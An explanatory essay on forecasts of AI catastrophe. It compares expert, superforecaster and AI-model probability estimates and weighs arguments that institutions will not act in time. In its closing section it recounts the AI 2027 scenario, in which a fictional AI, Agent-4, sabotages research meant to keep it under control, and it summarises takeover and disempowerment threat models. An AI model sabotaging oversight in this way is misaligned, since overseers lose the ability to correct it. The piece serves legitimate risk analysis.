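# Forecasts of AI Catastrophe and the Capacity of Institutions to Prevent It

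## What a forecast of AI catastrophe says and what it assumes about the response

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. No such event has happened, so estimates of its likelihood rest on judgement rather than on counts of past cases. These estimates come from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and interviews with well-known people in the field, and they differ widely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had two groups debate the risk over eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the groups' median forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%.

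A gap that size could come from different beliefs about the technology, or about what governments, companies and the public will do once the danger is apparent. A percentage alone doesn't show which. To be definite, a forecast needs an event, a threshold for counting it, a date, and an assumption about how people will respond in the meantime. Forecasters often leave that assumption unstated.

### Events and thresholds

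The Forecasting Research Institute used the 10% threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament brought together experts in subjects such as AI and biosecurity, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on shorter-term questions. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind it, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, each by several dates.

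A tenth of the roughly eight billion people alive is 800 million. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog essay on the tournament's results, says that probably nothing in recorded history would qualify. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades. The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the strict biological definition, in which nobody is left.

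Existential catastrophe means either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler definition that equates it with human extinction, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways humanity could lose control of its future without dying out. In an irreversible collapse, the survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may stay numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost any real influence over where civilisation goes and have no realistic way to regain it.

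So catastrophe and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one. If machines slowly and permanently took over power without killing anyone, that would count only as an existential catastrophe.

Researchers have to define these ideas in terms that a judge could check, and the definitions can leave out part of the original idea. Rosenberg and colleagues counted extinction, or a collapse that kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that kept the economy growing and several million people alive would not count, so someone who feared that outcome could honestly give a low probability.

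Other sources use "catastrophic" for much less severe harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, so a severe enough financial crash would qualify even if nobody died. SB 53, California's law on large AI developers (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) does use a figure of about 10% of humanity, but it counts the people a disaster affects, so mass unemployment could reach it. Any of these events could be likely even if an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

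People usually don't define p(doom), the informal term for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable. One commenter on the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* complains that it could refer to AI takeover, human extinction, extinction through AI takeover, or the loss of all value in the future, and expects the probabilities of these to be quite different.

### Dates and conditions

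A forecast's date matters because the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 can't be smaller than the chance of one by 2030. Someone can consistently give 0.5% for 2030 and 10% for 2100, so two people who each quote one of those figures may not disagree.

It is harder to predict what people will do in the meantime, and forecasters handle this in two ways. An unconditional forecast is an overall probability that includes the forecaster's own guess about the response. A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for conditional forecasts covering the five years to late 2030, under two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific safeguards. In the other, they adopt pragmatic mitigations. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for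 18 of 24 kinds of risk under business as usual, and for five with the mitigations.

An unconditional forecast is an average of conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is. For example, a forecaster might think the chance of catastrophe is 30% if nobody adds safeguards and 5% if governments impose strong ones, and that strong safeguards have a 40% chance. The overall forecast is then 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, which is 20%. A colleague who accepts both conditional figures but gives strong safeguards a 90% chance arrives at 7.5%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how likely governments are to impose strong safeguards.

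If people quote a forecast that assumes business as usual but leave out the assumption, it reads as an unconditional prediction and overstates the risk its maker expects. The forum post recommends distinguishing at least two probabilities: the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the chance of doom all things considered.

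Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about AI, goes further in the thread that the post reproduces. Among his reasons for disliking p(doom) are that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world, and that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning a probability of doom for each thing people might do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make a similar complaint from a policy perspective. They argue that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given course of action would change that probability. They want forecasters to ask how the outlook changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

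A probability, conditional or not, is only as reliable as the forecaster's calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% should occur. Nobody can yet check forecasters' calibration on AI catastrophe itself, and Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

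### Arrival and response

A simple multiplication separates beliefs about the technology from beliefs about the response:

P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous capability arrives) × P(response fails, given that it arrives)

Both probabilities refer to the same date. A dangerous capability here is an ability of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe if nobody prevented it. The response is everything people do to prevent the catastrophe, from safety engineering inside a company to a treaty. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, as long as every catastrophe on the list needs such a capability. Sienicki and Sienicki use a product of the same form for a later step and point out that it does not require the two parts to be independent.

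The inputs that follow are invented, and the only reason for choosing them is that they reproduce the 20% and the 0.12%. Suppose Ana and Ben both give the dangerous capability an 80% chance of arriving this century. Ana thinks the response would then fail one time in four:

0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20%

Ben thinks it would fail about one time in 670:

0.8 × 0.0015 = 0.0012, or 0.12%

Ana and Ben agree completely about when the technology will come, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 167. If Ana became certain that the capability was coming, her forecast would rise only from 20% to 25%. To reach Ben's forecast without changing her view of the response, she would have to cut the chance of arrival from 80% to about 0.5%. When two people both expect very powerful AI, a hundredfold disagreement has to come mostly from what they think happens after it arrives.

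Ben may still have little faith in government, because the chance that the response fails depends on how hard the danger is to control as well as on how well people try. That chance can be split, again with invented numbers, into the chance that ordinary precautions are not enough and the chance that institutions manage nothing better. Ana's 0.25 might be 0.5 × 0.5. Ben's 0.0015 might be 0.003 × 0.5, in which case he has the same low opinion of institutions as Ana but thinks that advanced AI is easy to keep in check. The forum post makes the same distinction, calling the difficulty of navigating superintelligence and the competence of humanity in doing so "fairly different questions". A low forecast alone is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster trusts governments or companies.

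The multiplication also leaves out the response's effect on which capabilities arrive, because it treats the response as something that happens only after arrival. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments enforce a halt on the most dangerous research, and that the dangerous capability has a 20% chance of arriving under a halt and an 80% chance without one. The overall chance of arrival is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 62%. If the capability does arrive, the chance that a halt was in force drops from 30% to about 10% (0.06 divided by 0.62). Institutions have then probably missed one chance to act already, so a forecaster who judges the response by how governments behave in general will be a little too hopeful about how they would behave in that situation.

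Existential outcomes such as gradual disempowerment can also happen without a catastrophe, so Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for them. The total probability of an existential outcome is then the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe times the chance that it ends in some permanent loss, plus the chance of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe. Leaving out the added term amounts to assuming that it is zero.

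Forecasts change over time, and the figure alone doesn't show why. The philosopher Toby Ord uses climate change to distinguish two reasons. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk itself, while evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than scientists had feared showed that the risk had been lower all along. If a forecast of AI catastrophe falls from 10% to 5%, the drop reflects well on institutions only if preventive efforts lowered the risk. Forecasts can also alter the response. Sarma and colleagues note that they affect funding, attract talent and signal urgency to regulators.

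### The parts of institutional capacity

Institutional capacity is the ability of governments, companies and other bodies to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out in time. These abilities are worth considering separately because an institution can be good at some and very bad at others.

Detection means finding out that a system is dangerous or that something has gone wrong. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, and Sarma and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make individual laboratories reluctant to measure or share how much AI is speeding up their own research. SB 53 tries to improve one part of detection by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate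 authority within 24 hours.

An official can receive a report without deciding what to do. Agreement means that the people with the power to act, who may include rival companies or states, settle on a response. Execution means that they carry out the response and it works. For example, a regulator has enough staff to inspect, or a company actually shuts a system down.

Speed matters for all of these. An otherwise adequate response that takes three years fails if the danger arrives in one. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same worry as a gap between the consequential things AI systems can do and the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability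 grows faster than control. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed unit, that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

A response needs every part to succeed, so it can fail fairly often even when each part is likely to work. If detection, agreement and execution each have a 0.9 probability of succeeding in time, given that the step before succeeded (these figures are also invented), the response succeeds 73% of the time and fails 27% of the time. The failure rate is roughly Ana's number, so she could reach that number without thinking badly of anyone.

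Many people trust institutions to prevent a catastrophe because institutions get more than one try. A warning event is a visible harm or near miss, short of catastrophe, that could prompt protective action. If two warning events come before the real danger, and the response has an independent 73% chance of succeeding at each of the three moments, the chance of failing every time is 0.27 cubed, or about 2%. Independence is a generous assumption, since whatever stopped a government from acting the first time may well stop it again. Much also depends on whether AI would cause such warning events before a catastrophe, and on whether anyone would act on them.

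### Three things that "optimistic" can mean

"Optimistic" and "pessimistic" can describe a forecaster's tone, the probability they give to catastrophe, or their assumption about the response. People treat these as one property, but forecasters are often optimistic in one sense and pessimistic in another.

A forecaster's tone can differ from the probability they give. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the low forecasters put the risk more than a hundred times lower than the other group did, yet one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another objected to being called a sceptic and considered themselves "risk concerned". Conversely, a person can state a 20% chance of disaster in a flat voice, and listeners may come away less worried than the number warrants.

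The probability someone gives for AI catastrophe does not determine what they assume about the response. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". (The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) The prediction that humanity won't solve the problem could be a claim about its technical difficulty, but "or even try very hard" is a claim about effort. Yudkowsky would like people to stop asking about p(doom) and ask instead what minimum policy would prevent extinction, which allows that some policy might. Someone can think both that doom is likely and that a sufficient response exists, if they doubt that anyone will carry it out. Contempt for governments is also compatible with a low probability,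 if the forecaster expects dangerous AI to arrive late or to be easy to control.

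## What experts, superforecasters and AI models forecast

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly asked experts and experienced forecasters for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting the same forecasts from AI models. Median forecasts for 2100 range from about 2% to about 12%. Some well-known people in AI give figures far outside that range, usually without specifying the event or date.

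### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The institute's write-ups differ on the split between superforecasters and experts. Williams, co-author of a companion post, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar, who co-wrote the institute's account of the AI results, reverses the two numbers. Williams's figures must be correct, since Hadshar's table of results has answers from 88 superforecasters. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 of them forecast AI risk as AI specialists.

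Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best scored highest. The hope is that people who can predict considered opinion are also good judges of the question itself. According to Hadshar, there is some evidence of this for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds for questions decades ahead.

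The AI experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap was proportionally even wider for nearer dates. The experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

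Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the two sides, despite the money offered for persuading people. This could be due as much to the format of the exercise as to the depth of the disagreement. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details, and describes their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

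After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that can cheaply substitute for all human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the 20 or so AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question counted extinction from any cause, not just AI. So doubts about whether AGI is coming explain only part of the superforecasters' low numbers. Presumably they also think that such AI would have great difficulty killing everyone, or that people would keep it under control. The teams' written reasons include both kinds of argument. Some participants expected regulation to reduce the risk, and others expected it to fail.

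A year later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They know the technology well but, as far as Grace and colleagues know, have no unusual skill at forecasting. They filled in a questionnaire without debating their answers in teams, and their forecasts were not scored.

To find out how much the wording mattered, Grace and colleagues gave random groups of respondents different versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause such an outcome, and 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the question specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, 661 researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. When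 it asked about future AI advances but set a 100-year limit, 655 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

These answers are inconsistent with each other. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022, when Grace and colleagues asked smaller groups both questions.

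But the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect of the wording. In the journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in 2025, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general wording and 51% did on the loss-of-control wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a shift of four percentage points moved the median from one popular answer to the next.

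### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about AI catastrophe, using the same threshold as the tournament. The median forecast was a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

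The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the panel's conditional forecasts. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the forecasts rise to 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years. The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 forecast rises more than twelvefold.

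In the rapid scenario, the arrival of a dangerous capability is almost a given, so the 10% is mostly a judgement about what happens afterwards. Even with AI this powerful by 2030, the median expert gives the world a 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe this century.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first.

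The panel expects harm on a smaller scale. The institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both give a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 31% chance of a major harm event by 2035. Medians don't multiply exactly, but this is about a hundred times the 0.3% chance they give to a catastrophe by 2030. Forecasters with these views expect a warning well before any catastrophe. They also gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

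In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. According to AIRO (2026), every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. At launch, the dashboard took the median of the forecasts by GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that on 10 September, the median probability of a catastrophe of the same size with AI as the proximate cause was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

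For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Opus 5 was the outlier and came closest to the human experts' 2%. AIRO's headline figure may change from week to week. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, October 2026) cites AIRO as giving less than 5% by 2050, perhaps from a later run.

Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The AI forecasts also aren't fully independent of the human ones, since a model that searches the web for evidence on AI catastrophe can easily find what the experts said.

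According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. If the LEAP panel makes the same mistake, it is giving too little weight to the rapid scenario, and its overall forecast of 5% by 2100 should be closer to the 10% it gives under rapid progress. This holds even if the panel is right about what happens after the technology arrives.

### Why the numbers differ

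The percentages below are medians, with means in brackets for the researcher survey.

| Forecasters | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Other date or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 30 AI experts (2022) | AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | – |
| Tournament, 88 superforecasters (2022) | AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | – |
| Tournament, 29 AI experts (2022) | Extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | – |
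| Tournament, 88 superforecasters (2022) | Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | – |
| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | – | – | – | No date: 5% (16.2%) |
| 661 AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from inability to control AI | – | – | – | No date: 10% (19.4%) |
| 655 AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | – | – | – | Within 100 years: 5% (14.4%) |
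| LEAP experts (May–June 2026) | AI catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | – |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% | – |
| LEAP experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | – | 62% | – | – |
| LEAP superforecasters | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | – | 70% | – | – |
| LEAP public sample | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | – | 35% | – | – |
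| Four AI models (September 2026) | AI catastrophe | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | – |

Much of the variation comes from how severe an event must be to count. The tournament's AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction. The LEAP experts put the probability by 2050 at 2% when the threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, and at 62% when it was 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave much higher figures, but also for a lower threshold, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Forecasters also disagree about when to attribute a disaster to AI. Some LEAP forecasters wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people who expect the same war could therefore give different probabilities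 of an AI catastrophe.

The target date can matter even more. On a single day in September, the AI models' median forecast was 0.01% for the next twelve months and 12.3% for 2100, more than a thousand times higher. When people make the forecast also matters. The tournament's participants stopped updating their numbers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The tournament's experts and the LEAP experts are different people who came to the question in different ways, so the drop from 12% to 5% doesn't by itself show that experts have become less worried. According to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a comment on its announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, against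 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The tournament's AI specialists may not have been very specialised. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who didn't notice anyone with substantial machine-learning expertise among the participants he dealt with. There were also so few AI specialists that the 95% confidence interval around their median forecast for extinction runs from 0.49% to 10%.

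The superforecasters are a selected group too, and a fairly small social circle. Participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' answers, tended to give lower risks. The superforecasters scored better than the experts, but this is limited evidence for their judgement. Hadshar points out that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and that the superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that neither group had an overall advantage on questions with known answers.

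In the tournament, people who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Their AI forecasts may partly reflect how fragile they think the world is, or how much they trust people to cope with danger of any kind.

The researcher survey drew on a much broader population, but only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. They checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Respondents who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which.

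The headline figure also depends on whether it is a median or a mean. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%, close to the real survey's 5% and 16%. The median describes the typical researcher and ignores how extreme the highest answers are. Someone who trusted every respondent equally and needed one probability to act on would use the mean, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. Journalists can truthfully report either figure as AI researchers' estimate of the risk, and readers will probably think the two come from different surveys.

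Wording can change forecasts much more than it did for the loss-of-control question. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and separately when they could do so for every occupation. The aggregate forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. For the catastrophe questions, the format of the answer may matter most. When the tournament's organisers surveyed college graduates about extinction risk from AI, the estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they asked. People gave far lower numbers when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, after seeing example odds for other rare events.

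That comparison changed both the odds format and the examples, and commenters on the tournament's announcement disagreed about which caused the effect. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker for experts and superforecasters, because experts had mostly made up their minds beforehand and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That's plausible, but a critic replied that an effect this large could shrink a thousandfold and still transform the results. Until somebody runs the experiment on experts, it is hard to know how far to trust the table's small percentages, especially those below 1%.

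An early question to the LEAP panel led to a different dispute about wording. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would at that point choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability, because someone 51% sure that 30% of panellists would choose a scenario would give the same answer as someone 99% sure of it. A member of the research team at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but the institute later corrected both the report and the post.

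The critics also complained that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that respondents had no slower option. The researcher replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so a person who expected less progress could still pick "slow". This dispute doesn't undermine the catastrophe forecasts of 2026, because the institute asked for those probabilities directly. But it does make the 23% unsuitable as a weight for combining the panel's slow and rapid forecasts into an overall figure.

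### Public estimates without a threshold

Most of the numbers that reach the public come from individuals. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several estimates of p(doom): 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The list gives no threshold or date for any of them. These estimates look wildly pessimistic compared with those in the table, but part of the difference could be that they cover a broader event or a longer period.

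Estimates without a definition also change as people repeat them. Axios describes Amodei's figure as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which could fall far short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, contrasting the figure with its own panel's forecasts, describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades and omits the lower end of the range. The institute specialises in precise forecasts, so casual readers are probably even more likely to mistake which event an estimate refers to.

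Comparisons of risks, like probabilities, are hard to interpret when they don't define the outcome. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a prominent sceptic, has said that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. The tournament's superforecasters ranked the two risks differently depending on how severe a catastrophe they were considering. They put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI. For extinction, they put AI at 0.38% and nuclear weapons at 0.074%.

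Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and Harford quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford also observes that people make predictions for reasons besides accuracy, such as starting a conversation, getting attention or building a reputation. Someone who gives a round number on a podcast may therefore not be willing to bet on it.

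Some public estimates specify both an event and a date, which makes them easier to compare. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The median LEAP expert, assuming rapid progress, gives a 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gives more than twice that probability to a far worse event, more than a decade sooner. Differences in definition can't explain the gap, because a worse event with an earlier deadline should be less likely. The part of the post that Harford quotes doesn't include any assumptions about what governments and companies would do during the decade.

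## The case that institutions will not act in time

Some pessimists explain in detail what they expect governments and companies to do, and why they think it won't be enough. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario, with dates, in which an American company loses control of its AI during a race with China. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people gradually losing their influence without any AI system suddenly seizing power.

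These writers expect governments to fail at different steps. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that leaders will recognise the danger in time to stop it. In *AI 2027*, the US government learns of the danger, debates it and makes the wrong decision. Kulveit and colleagues think governments may lose both the means and the motive to protect people, because governments will no longer depend on them. Evidence that governments can avoid one of these failures would not resolve the concerns about the others.

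### Speed

Laws take years to pass, while AI companies release new models every few months. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this delay gives employers another reason to replace people with AI. A company that hires a person has to pay at least the minimum wage, follow safety rules and contribute to social security, but it faces few comparable costs when it uses AI.

The argument gets much stronger if AI speeds up AI research, because each generation of systems then helps build the next one sooner. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 with the help of its AI. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. A shortage of computing power for experiments slows the copies, but OpenBrain still makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress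 every week. At that pace, it could make about two years of progress within SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting a safety incident.

Nobody knows whether the feedback will be that strong. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the US think tank IFP, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says people understand much less about how far this would accelerate AI or what risks it would pose.

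The scenario's authors have moved their dates, first later and then earlier. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes the lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, as writing that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

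The largest revision came in November 2026, after the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that level by then below 4%. They now all expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would choose them over the world's best human team working without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports a more extreme prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that AI systems could take over within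 six to twelve months, but notes that there are many sceptics.

The November revision depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors and couldn't determine why their earlier model had been wrong. Planning around their exact date would be unwise. But a government that needs three years to pass a law can't take much comfort from forecasts that can move by more than a year in a few months.

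Speed alone doesn't guarantee failure, though. A government that had already decided when to stop a project, and had the means to stop it, would only have to carry out its plan. The speed argument is mostly against waiting for the danger to become clear before designing a response.

### Competition

The US government in *AI 2027* is fairly active. In August 2027, US officials plan for an AI going rogue and agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but officials would rather extend America's lead. China wants a treaty because it has only 10% of the world's computing power, against 70% for American companies, but its approaches to US diplomats produce no agreement.

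In the *AI 2027* scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain finds signs in September 2027 that its AI model Agent-4 is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. A whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that the leading Chinese company is two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, with some quick fixes that make the warning signs go away without solving the problem.

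Detection works in this story, and the government responds within weeks. But those involved can't agree to pause, because the drawbacks of pausing are obvious and immediate while the danger is still open to dispute. In a second, more hopeful ending, the project slows down.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure on companies and states. A company that keeps strict human oversight of its decisions will lose ground to one that lets AI make them faster, and a state that relies on people for its defence will lose ground to rivals that use AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere,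 they might gain a couple of years.

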